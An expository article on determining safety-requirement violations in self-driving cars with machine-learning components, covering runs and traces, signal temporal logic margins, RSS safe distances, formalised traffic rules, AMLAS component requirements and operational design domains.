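# How safety violations are determined in autonomous systems with machine-learning components

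## The system, its safety requirement and its environment

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them for long periods without a human operator. Self-driving cars are the most familiar example; others include drones, underwater vehicles and home robots. Most autonomous systems now use machine learning (ML). A self-driving car, for instance, passes its camera images to a neural network that engineers trained on labelled pictures of vehicles and pedestrians. An ML component is a part, like this network, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

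Failures of such machines have already killed people. Their makers therefore set safety requirements, which are conditions on what the whole machine does, and then have to find out whether it meets them. Engineers do much of this work for conventional software by reading and analysing the code. They can learn much less from the code of a system with ML components, so they spend much of their effort running the machine, in a simulator or on a road, and examining what happened.

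### A car that must keep its distance

In one self-driving car design, a front-facing camera sends images of city traffic to an obstacle detector. The detector is a deep neural network that draws a box around each object it finds, labels the object as a vehicle or a pedestrian, and estimates how uncertain the label is. A predictor estimates where each detected object will be over the next few moments, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) experimented on a car with this design. The car ran Pylot, an open-source driving system, in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator.

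The safety requirement was that the car must never come closer than 1.5 m to the vehicle in front. The figure comes from a rule of thumb that a driver who stops behind another car should still see its rear tyres and a little asphalt. The test drives included junctions with traffic lights, where a much larger minimum would have caused false alarms in ordinary queues. The figure is therefore a compromise, and a car following two metres behind another at motorway speed would meet the requirement and still be in great danger.

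A safety requirement addresses a hazard, a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is a gap too short to absorb a sudden stop. Engineers usually start from hazards and work towards requirements. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), they identify the hazards, assess how likely and how serious each one is, devise mitigations, and then write down what the system must do.

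The 1.5 m requirement concerns two vehicles, one of which the car's makers do not control, and does not mention images or detectors. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) similarly explains that a rule forbidding a test vehicle to collide with pedestrians covers the pedestrians as well as the vehicle, so testers have to examine the two together.

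The car is expected to keep its distance only within its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which its designers intend it to work, such as road types, weather, times of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. ASAM, an automotive standards body, gives the examples of a motorway system whose ODD might include only dry, four-lane divided motorways, and a slow shuttle whose ODD might include fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists. Safety guarantees may not hold outside the ODD, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Even a narrow ODD contains many scenarios. A scenario is one concrete situation, defined by a stretch of road, the weather, the other vehicles and pedestrians present, and the car's starting point and destination.

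### Why training data and code are not a specification

In a traditional design, each component has a written functional specification that a reviewer can check the code against. A learned detector's code mainly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. A good detector and a bad one could have identical code and differ only in these numbers, which training produces.

According to the National Academies, the set of training examples takes the place of the specification. It is a poor substitute because nobody can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of image and laser-scanner reading, so the examples always leave gaps. Developers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their two labels. This is hard to ensure for some kinds of ML algorithm. The examples themselves can also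 mislead. One classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear. Human annotators misplace or forget bounding boxes, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, which on a road may be the dangerous ones.

To write a proper specification, engineers would have to state in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, and the National Academies see no clear way to do this. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and ML researchers, describes the same gap. Safety requirements use concepts such as "vehicle" and "distance", a neural network works on collections of pixels, and the mapping between the two remains an open problem. Nobody can currently derive from the 1.5 m rule a condition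 on the detector's output that is right for every image.

A second difficulty is that even a perfect specification of the detector would not determine whether the whole system is safe. In an example from Sharifi and colleagues, the detector labels an animal crossing the road as a pedestrian, and the car stops. This counts as a detector error, but the car did what it should have done. A system made of reliable components can also have an accident because of the way the components interact. Troubitsyna and colleagues conclude that safety is "a system property, not an ML component property", and they regard the phrase "safety metric for ML" as a contradiction.

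How much a component's failure reduces safety depends on the environment as well as on the rest of the system. In the probabilistic model of *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a perception failure with a probability of one in a thousand reduces safety more on an open stretch than at an intersection during fast driving, but less during slow driving. These results come from a model and not from accident records, but they suggest that danger is hard to infer from an error rate alone.

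The detector's accuracy still matters. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building the safety argument for an ML component, requires developers to identify the errors the component may make. They must then show that those errors will not lead to a violation of the safety requirements, given the design of the system around it.

### Once round the loop

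Engineers often describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sharifi and colleagues divide this cycle into discrete time steps. At step $t$, the world is in state $e_t$, which covers the road, the weather, the other vehicles and the car itself. The camera takes an image of the world. The car's software prepares the image, for example by converting it to greyscale, and passes it to the detector as the input $in_{m,t}$. The detector outputs boxes and labels, $out_{m,t}$, which the predictor, planner and controller turn into a driving command, $out_{s,t}$. The car executes the command while other road users also move, and the camera takes its next image of the resulting state, $e_{t+1}$.

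A run is a single execution of the system in a scenario, whether simulated or physical. It repeats the cycle from the first step to the last step $T$, and the record of the run, $\langle e_1, e_2, \dots, e_T \rangle$, is called the trace. To judge the example car, Sharifi and colleagues measured the distance to the vehicle in front at every time step and marked the run as unsafe if the distance ever fell below 1.5 m.

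Control engineers write the same loop as three functions. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) these are the dynamics $f$ of the vehicle, the controller $g$ and the learned perception $h$. Leaving the environment aside, the next state is roughly $f(x, g(h(x)))$, where $x$ is the present state, including position, speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. The safety requirement is that $x$ must stay out of a set of unsafe values. The notation makes it clear that the requirement applies to the true distance, while the controller receives only the estimate from $h$.

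In this loop, whether a detection error leads to a violation depends on how long the error lasts and how far apart the cars are. Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), 12 m apart, when the one in front brakes to a halt at 5 m/s². The following car can brake equally hard, but its detector misses the car in front for the first $\tau$ seconds, so it continues at 10 m/s during that time. Both cars need 10 m to stop once they brake, so the final gap is $12 - 10\tau$ metres. A lapse of 0.5 seconds leaves 7 m, which comfortably meets the safety requirement, while a lapse of 1.1 seconds leaves 1 m, which violates it. If the cars had started 25 m apart, the same 1.1-second lapse would have left 14 m.

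The lapse also changes the images the detector receives next. As the gap closes, the car in front grows in the image and may extend past its edges. This image might be easier or harder for the detector than the one before, but it would not have arisen if the detector had worked at the first moment. A recording of a drive in which the detector worked does not contain it. So the detector's errors on recorded images may not match the car's violations, and nobody can work out the violations from those errors without knowing how the rest of the loop responds.

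### The claim and its two questions

For reasons like these, Sharifi and colleagues write in their introduction that the violation of a safety requirement "can only be determined if the system is executed within its operational ...". They later extend this to the "satisfaction or violation" of the requirement.

Sharifi and colleagues offer the statement as one reason why their own task is demanding, and do not set out to prove it. Most of the support for it is in the surrounding discussion. The outcome depends on both the scenario and the detector's behaviour. Experts can reason about hazards without running the system, using established techniques such as fault trees, but Sharifi and colleagues doubt that such reasoning can catch every way in which opaque components interact. "Executed" also includes simulation. All their own runs took place in the CARLA simulator, so they executed the system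 in a model of its operational environment.

Regulators seem to work from a similar premise. A UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and manufacturers will have to support their case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the draft rules call for a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, rather than a single pass mark. The package's draft regulation on vehicle approval is still pending, and governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to it (United Nations, 2026).

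The statement covers two questions that call for quite different evidence. One is whether this run violated the requirement. The other is whether any run within the ODD would. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, a trace $\mathbf{s}$ either satisfies a safety property $\psi$ or does not, and the first question asks which. The second asks whether there is any sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ in the environment, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car braking, whose resulting trace $f(\mathbf{x})$ fails to satisfy $\psi$. (Here $f$ stands for the whole loop and not only for the vehicle's dynamics.)

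For the first question, the statement is close to a truism. A run that has not taken place has no trace on which to measure the 1.5 m. Someone might predict the outcome beforehand, but would have to wait for the run to learn whether the prediction was right.

The dispute is over the second question, and its two possible answers require different amounts of evidence. Corso and colleagues define a safety property as one specifying that a certain bad event will not occur, so a single trace containing the event is enough to show a violation. If the car once comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front, in a scenario that belongs to the ODD, then the system can violate its requirement within the ODD. Any number of runs without a violation leaves the question open as long as other scenarios remain. Sharifi and colleagues varied seven elements of a scenario, including the curve of the road, the density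 of pedestrians and the weather, and a simulation took about five minutes on average. If each element had only ten possible values, there would be ten million scenarios, and one machine would need about 95 years to run each of them once. Even that would not settle the question, because CARLA moves its pedestrians at random and the same scenario can end differently the next time.

This makes the wider wording of the claim awkward. If only running the system can show that it satisfies a requirement, and nobody can run it in every scenario, then nobody can show that it satisfies the requirement throughout its ODD. Sharifi and colleagues accept something like this conclusion. They call it unrealistic to treat any region of scenarios and detector behaviours as completely safe or unsafe, and work with probabilities of violation instead. Corso and colleagues likewise list estimating the probability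 of failure as a separate task from finding a failure and finding the most likely one.

The alternative is a mathematical proof that covers all runs at once. Sharifi and colleagues grant that such methods give guarantees, but set them aside because they work only for certain kinds of network and scale badly. These objections are practical, so the word "only" in their claim still seems too strong in principle. However, a proof concerns a model of the car and the street. Troubitsyna and colleagues observe that a proof shows correctness relative to a context, which someone still has to describe and compare with the real one.

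## Writing a safety requirement that a run can be checked against

Whether engineers run a system or prove something about a model of it, they need a requirement exact enough that two people with the same trace would reach the same verdict. To get one from a hazard analysis, they have to turn each hazard into a sentence about the system, and then turn that sentence into a calculation on measurable quantities. They make choices at each step, and a different choice can turn a pass into a violation for the same run.

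### From a hazard to a sentence

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes one requirement through these steps for a lane-centring function, which uses a camera and a learned lane detector to steer a car along the middle of a motorway lane. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane or hits something. The whole system must therefore keep the car's outline within a "safe drivable area" under all conditions in the ODD, with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour.

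Someone with the trace of a single run can check only the part of the sentence about staying inside the area. They can't check the failure rate, because one failure in $10^8$ hours is one in about 11,000 years of continuous driving.

That part needs numbers too. Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed a car 1.8 m wide travelling at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide, which leaves 0.95 m on each side when the car is centred. They required that the error in the car's estimated sideways position not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive camera frames, or about 1.4 seconds at the frame rate their other figures imply. They excluded overtaking, so these numbers don't apply to lane changes.

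For contrast, they give a requirement written in a conventional template: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the next component. A detector could arguably meet this requirement even if every position it output were wrong.

### From a sentence to a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on measured quantities that change over time. Its statements are built from predicates, which are inequalities that are true or false at a given moment, such as $d \ge 1.5$ for a gap $d$ in metres. Operators such as "always" and "until" combine predicates into statements about a whole trace. STL also assigns each statement a margin, known in the technical literature as robustness, which is a number that is positive when the trace meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using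 Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules for assigning this margin, which in their most common version are as follows.

| Formula | When a trace meets it | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| $d \ge 1.5$ | The gap is at least 1.5 m at this step | $d - 1.5$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ ("not") | $\varphi$ is false | The margin of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ ("and") | Both parts are true | The smaller of the two margins |
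| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ is true at every step | The smallest margin at any step |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ is true at one step or more | The largest margin at any step |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\varphi_2$ ("until") | $\varphi_2$ is true at some step, and $\varphi_1$ at every step before it | For each possible changeover step, the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s margin there and $\varphi_1$'s lowest margin before it; then the largest of these |

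The minimum and maximum follow from the meanings of "always" and "eventually". *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as an "and" across every moment of the run, so the run fails if the condition fails at any moment. It treats "eventually" as an "or", so the condition has to hold at only one moment.

The example car must never come closer than 1.5 m to the vehicle in front, which is written as $\mathbf{G}(d \ge 1.5)$. Suppose a run gives five sampled distances of 6.0, 3.2, 1.9, 1.3 and 1.8 m. Subtracting 1.5 from each gives 4.5, 1.7, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3. The margin is the smallest of these, −0.2 m. Because it is negative, the car violated the requirement, even though the distance recovered to 1.8 m at the end.

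A theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) guarantees that a trace with a positive margin satisfies the formula and a trace with a negative margin violates it. The theorem does not cover a margin of exactly zero. A car that stops at exactly 1.5 m has met a requirement of "at least 1.5 m", but no real sensor could measure the distance precisely enough to confirm this.

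The size of the margin is also useful. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define it by how much a signal can be disturbed before the verdict changes. They show two signals that satisfy the same formula, one of them barely, and a little random noise makes that one fail. If a run of the example car passes with a margin of 0.4 m and the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 m, the pass stands. If the margin is only 0.1 m, the car may have violated the requirement despite the pass.

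The standard margin reflects only the worst moment. A gap of 1.3 m gives −0.2 m whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute, although most people would call the longer one more dangerous. Halder and colleagues list many alternatives, including averages over time and measures of how early or late an event happens, and propose one that combines a violation's depth with its duration. The choice of measure matters most when ranking violations or searching for worse ones. A yes-or-no verdict depends only on the margin's sign, though some versions smoothed for easier calculation are approximate and can get the sign wrong.

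Writing the formula can also introduce errors. The "until" operator in the table requires the second condition to come true at some point. If an engineer uses it for "the car stays behind the stop line until the light is green", a car that waits correctly at a red light for the whole recording violates the formula, because the light never changes. Fainekos and Pappas also define a "release" operator, which requires a condition to hold unless another event lifts it, and this fits the requirement better.

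The lane-centring requirement has a similar problem. In STL it is written $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,143]}(|e| \le 0.66)$, which means that for every frame, the error $e$ must be within 0.66 m in that frame or one of the next 143. Halder and colleagues use a definition of "eventually" that covers only steps inside the recording. If the error is 0.7 m in the last frame, there is no later frame in which it could recover, so the run violates the formula even though the original sentence would have allowed it. Halder and colleagues mention user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret STL formulas, and add that in practice experts write the formulas or derive them from data.

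### What happens between the samples

The five distances in the example are samples, and the gap also had values at the times between them. If the recorder had kept only every other sample, the trace would have been 6.0, 1.9 and 1.8 m. The margin would have been +0.3 m, and the same drive would have passed.

Filling in the missing values does not necessarily help. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026), which defines margins for a related logic, notes that a sampled signal has no definite values between samples until someone chooses an interpolation method. Straight lines are a common choice, but a straight line from 1.9 m to 1.8 m never falls below 1.8 m, so it would have missed the dip to 1.3 m.

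Fainekos and Pappas give a condition under which a signal that passes at the samples also passes between them. Roughly, the signal must not be able to change between two samples by more than the margin. If the gap can shrink at no more than 10 m/s and the sampled margin is 0.3 m, the samples must be no more than 0.03 seconds apart. A violation needs no such condition, because a single accurate reading of 1.3 m shows that the car was too close.

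### A safe distance that depends on speed

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the fixed minimum with a formula that accounts for speed, because a moving car needs room to brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the company Mobileye as a mathematical interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others (*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, 2017).

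They imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs a reaction time $\rho$ to respond, and may even be accelerating during it. It then brakes with a force that it can be relied on to achieve, until both cars have stopped. The distance is safe if they do not touch:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f} \,\right]_+$$

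Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the reaction time, $b_r$ is the least braking it will then apply, and $b_f$ is the front car's hardest braking. The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

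In this example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The terms are 10, 0.25, 55.125 and 25, so $d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 = 40.375$ m. If the rear car follows at a constant 30 m, its margin is +28.5 m under the 1.5 m rule, which it satisfies, and about −10.4 m under the RSS distance, which it violates.

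Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a gap below $d_{\min}$ dangerous, but they do not always blame the rear car for it. They define a proper response: after the reaction time, the rear car must brake by at least $b_r$ for as long as the danger lasts. Suppose another driver cuts in and suddenly leaves a gap of 30 m. The car behind would immediately violate the formula "always keep at least $d_{\min}$", but it would violate RSS only if it then failed to brake as required. A car that stays at 30 m without braking violates both.

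They prove by induction, from one non-dangerous moment to the next, that a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car does not brake harder than $b_f$ and does not reverse. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction, states the scope of such results explicitly. Its single-lane scenario contains two vehicles travelling in the same direction, under what it calls a "no comet" assumption. It also notes that proper responses can be harsh, which reduces comfort and uses more fuel.

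The verdict depends heavily on the parameters. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance in the example falls to 22 m, and the constant gap of 30 m passes. Allowing for any braking by the car in front, however hard, would mean letting $b_f$ go to infinity. The last term would vanish and the safe distance would rise to about 65 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for wet or icy roads, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. That seems right, and it makes the verdict partly a policy decision.

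### Which vehicle is in front?

Both distance rules can be applied only once someone has identified the vehicle in front. This is easy on a straight road, but where a lane divides, which vehicle is in front depends on the branch the car takes.

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework for writing road-safety rules and checking them by computer. It describes a road as a network of linked lanes and a vehicle as a moving stretch of occupied lane, and calls such stretches zones. The user writes rules in the programming language Haskell, building them from zones, actions such as entering a lane, and forecasts of where each vehicle will be. The software makes one forecast for each choice open to the car and returns a separate verdict on each. It calculates positions at the moments that matter, such as when two vehicles are closest, rather than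 at evenly spaced times.

A safety requirement can be written as two rules. The first identifies the vehicles in front of the car, including any oncoming vehicle that is about to enter its lane. The second requires a time to collision of more than two seconds, meaning that the car and those vehicles must not be on course to touch within that time.

In the worked case, a car travels at 5 m/s towards a fork. The vehicle just beyond the fork on the left also moves at 5 m/s, and the one on the right moves at 2 m/s. Each is 5.5 m ahead of the car, measured bumper to bumper. The gap on the left stays constant, so that branch meets the rule. The gap on the right closes at 3 m/s, which leaves about 1.8 seconds before a collision, so that branch violates the rule. If the car first slows to 2 m/s, it no longer reaches the fork within two seconds and the violation disappears.

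Time to collision is a third way to judge following distance, and its results differ from those of the other two. The table compares all three in simple scenes with constant speeds, using the RSS parameters from the example above.

| Scene | Gap of at least 1.5 m | RSS safe distance | More than 2 s to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars at 20 m/s, 30 m apart | Met | Not met (needs 40.4 m) | Met (gap not closing) |
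| Both cars stationary, 1 m apart | Not met | Met (needs 0.4 m) | Met (gap not closing) |
| Rear car at 20 m/s, front car at 10 m/s, 15 m apart | Met | Not met (needs 59.1 m) | Not met (1.5 s) |

Each row applies all three rules to the same measurements. This qualifies the claim by Sharifi and colleagues that only running the system can determine a violation. The run produces the trace, but two people who agree on every number in it can still disagree about whether a violation occurred if they have chosen different requirements.

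Labzhaniia and colleagues evaluated MakSafe only on the fork, which involves three vehicles, and in a speed test on an artificial road network with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles. In the speed test, one check took between about 23 and 61 microseconds, which is fast enough to use while driving. They did not compare the verdicts with recorded traffic, accidents or the behaviour of a driving system, and they state that a verdict holds only under the forecast that surrounding vehicles keep a constant acceleration. The framework does not yet handle curved roads, and a machine-checked proof that its calculations match its definitions is still to come.

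Other researchers give up exact distances to make relations between vehicles easier to express. In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) divide the road into a grid and add operators for "front", "back", "left" and "right", and names for individual vehicles. An engineer can then write directly that one car stays behind another while a third overtakes. They intend the logic for planning motorway manoeuvres, where the order of the vehicles matters more than their coordinates. A grid with car-length cells could not distinguish a gap of 1.3 m from one of 1.9 m.

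### Turning traffic law into formulas

Many requirements come from traffic law, which legislators wrote for human readers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to formalise it. Researchers have written German rules for motorways and intersections in temporal logic, drawing also on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They have checked a few of these rules, such as the safe-distance rule, with proof software. Encoding an entire traffic code takes so much work that researchers usually start with a small part.

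Vague terms are one obstacle. Manas and colleagues give the example of a "sufficient" distance and suggest that a margin helps because it shows how far a driver was from the limit, though it doesn't determine where the limit should be. *SanDRA* (2025), a system for checking a language model's driving decisions, expresses the safe-distance rule in the German road traffic regulations as a predicate that is true only if the gap exceeds a calculated threshold. That threshold depends on how hard each vehicle can brake, so deciding what distance is legally sufficient raises the same question about braking as RSS.

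Rules also leave out facts that every driver knows. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. Under one of them, a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. To apply this rule, a computer also needs the information that the road has at least two lanes, that the line separates opposing traffic, and that overtaking normally involves changing lanes.

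They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to translate each rule into the logic-programming language Prolog. It got 75% right with a prompt that made it first identify the parts of the rule and describe the scene. It got 60% right from the plain rules and 55% from a simplified English version, even though both of those prompts included nineteen worked examples. The gap between the best two methods is only three rules out of twenty. GPT-4.1 was also well behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared, so the success rate is probably out of date. The more lasting difficulty may be that a wrong translation can run without an error message, so somebody who understands the law has to notice it. Even a correct translation contains terms such as "solid white line" and "oncoming lane", which a checker has to find in the trace.

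The law also differs between places. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares British and American rules for a car intended for sale in both countries, and sorts them into four levels by how binding they are. A car that keeps to the left follows British rules but breaks American ones, so a formalised rule has to state where it applies.

Exceptions and conflicts are harder to handle. Halder and colleagues describe a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. It can stay in its lane and make no progress, or cross the lane boundary and pass. An engineer could write an exception for this case, but they say that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is often intractable. The usual alternative is to rank the rules and let the car break the less important one.

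Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, introduced a general form of ranking that they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. The order does not have to be complete. According to *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), two rules may be equally important, or the rulebook may leave them incomparable. Leaving them incomparable accurately reflects cases where nobody has decided between, say, a legal duty and a local custom. As Halder and colleagues point out, the drawback is that a car can end up with several options and no basis for choosing among them.

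Halder and colleagues therefore rank every rule strictly and compare options on the top rule first, using the next one only to break a tie. In their example, a path that hits something ranks last, however much progress it makes. Among paths that avoid a collision, one that passes the broken-down vehicle and returns to its lane ranks above one that gets further but never returns. The drawback is that even a tiny difference on a high rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues reduce this problem by rounding the violations into steps, so that nearly equal ones count as ties.

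When rules are ranked, a verdict depends on whether the car had to cross the line, as well as whether it did. A trace can show the crossing, but to judge whether it was necessary, a checker also needs information the trace doesn't contain: which other paths the car could have taken at that moment, and which rules each would have broken.

### Requirements for the learned component

All the requirements so far concern the whole car, but the developers of an obstacle detector need a target for the detector itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* includes a procedure for deriving one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the procedure for a car that has to obey stop signs.

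They start with how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. From the number of signs the car will meet on such a journey, they obtain the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they next ask in how many of those frames the detector has to succeed for the car to respond, and at what distance, given its top speed and its braking on a bad road. This leads to three requirements on the detector:

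- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

These statements still concern signs and metres. In the next stage, Paterson and colleagues translate them into a requirement that developers can measure on labelled images: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score for object detectors that combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The score must also hold up under specified variations in rain, fog, glare, light, and damage to or obstruction of the sign.

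The AMLAS safety argument includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety process has correctly identified the requirements allocated to the component. Under AMLAS, developers also justify how they translate those requirements into a score, usually with an expert review or simulations of a system whose component meets the requirements.

Such evidence can make the derivation plausible but does not establish it. A detector can score an average of 0.90 over a large set of test images and still miss one partly hidden sign in every frame, in which case the car would drive past that sign each time. The figure of 95% of frames likewise does not specify which frames the detector may miss. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* adds that developers verify component requirements for a specified environment and under stated assumptions, so a change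 in either can invalidate the link between the score and the car's safety.

The lane-centring study shows how much a numerical requirement can depend on judgement. Shahbeigi and colleagues note that AMLAS offers only high-level guidance on writing such requirements, and try to supply the detail. They modelled how detection errors might persist from frame to frame, and concluded that the detector had to be right in at least 97.3% of cases. They then set the requirement at 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors, citing other safeguards in the design and the results of offline validation. The lower figure may be adequate, but it is no longer derived from the hazard by calculation.

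One of their other requirements seems to contain a mistake. It limits the mean squared error of detected lane positions to 0.66 m, the same figure as in the requirement on the car's estimated position, but squared error is measured in square metres. A detector whose lane positions were always off by 0.8 m would have a mean squared error of 0.64 m² and would pass, even though the limit was meant to keep errors within 0.66 m. Each requirement in the study has a documented link to the one above it, which makes such a mistake easier to find but does not prevent it.

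### Harms that the formula leaves out

A car can meet its requirement and still do something dangerous that the requirement does not cover. The 1.5 m rule does not account for the vehicle behind, for example, so a car that brakes violently at every shadow would satisfy it. Paterson and colleagues included false detections in their requirements because a car that stops for a nonexistent stop sign may be hit from behind. RSS deliberately leaves out a different group of harms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to ensure that a car never causes an accident, but they accept that a car boxed in on a busy motorway cannot guarantee that it won't be hit.

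Many researchers who test self-driving cars in simulation require the car to stay in its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) examines this requirement. It shows one simulated car that runs a red light and another that drives over sharp-edged speed bumps at 50 km/h towards solid posts. Both tests count as passes because neither car left its lane.

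Fifty people then rated the safety of simulated drives on a five-point scale. They watched the drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat, on roads with and without obstacles. In some drives they could control the speed. Their ratings of both passing and failing tests varied with the complexity of the scene and whether they could intervene, neither of which is part of the lane-keeping requirement.

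People can feel unsafe when they are not in danger, and a person who controls the car's speed may feel safer without being safer. The study also used only a few generated roads and a single, very simple requirement, so it does not show how people would judge a car that followed RSS or a full set of traffic rules. The red light is the stronger evidence, because the verdict was clearly wrong even without a survey. An engineer could correct it by adding a rule about traffic lights. The speed bumps would take more work because, as Birchler and colleagues point out, the lane-keeping check is applied at a single point in time, whereas judging how a car handles a bump requires checking its behavior over a short period.

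## Defining the operating environment and telling when a run is inside it

The example car's safety requirement applies only inside its operational design domain (ODD). If a trace shows a gap of 1.3 m, an engineer has to check the rain, the light, the road and the car's speed at that moment before counting the gap as a violation. The engineer can do this only if the makers defined the ODD precisely enough and someone recorded those conditions.

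### How engineers write an ODD

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines driving automation terms. ASAM quotes the 2021 edition, which defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is designed to function. Each feature has one ODD, so the ODD of a motorway feature that works by day and by night covers both.

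An operational design domain (ODD) records the conditions in which the makers intend the car to work. The standard *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) has separate terms for the conditions that actually exist. The target operational domain is the conditions in the place where the car will work, and the current operational domain is the conditions around the car at this moment. If the place includes conditions outside the ODD, the makers need extra safety measures for them.

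The attributes in an ODD usually come from a published list. The British Standards Institution produced an early one, PAS 1883, in BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). ISO built its standard on that list, and BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard. Both lists have three main groups:

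- scenery, which covers fixed things such as roads, junctions and tunnels;
- environmental conditions, which cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections;
- dynamic elements, which cover other road users and the speed of the car itself.

Each group is divided into more specific attributes. Under ISO's rules, an ODD that includes a group or attribute also includes everything under it. An ODD that allows "rainfall" without setting a limit therefore allows even very heavy rain.

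BSI suggests bands for rain: light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and cloudburst above that. It also requires the author of an ODD to state the period and area over which rainfall is averaged, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. Suppose an ODD allows only light rain, and a car hits something during ten seconds of rain at 12 mm/h in an otherwise dry minute. The rain averages 2 mm/h over that minute, so the collision counts as inside the ODD if rainfall is averaged over one minute, but outside it if rainfall is averaged over those ten seconds.

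BSI's examples show why people want a format that computers can check. One is a checklist, which cannot express dependencies between attributes. The matching text version can add the exception that the car may not use motorways in rain. Both versions limit bends to a "radius of curvature" of 1/500 m. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of 1/500 per metre, which means a radius of 500 m. A human reader will probably correct this without noticing, but a computer would allow only bends with a radius under 2 mm.

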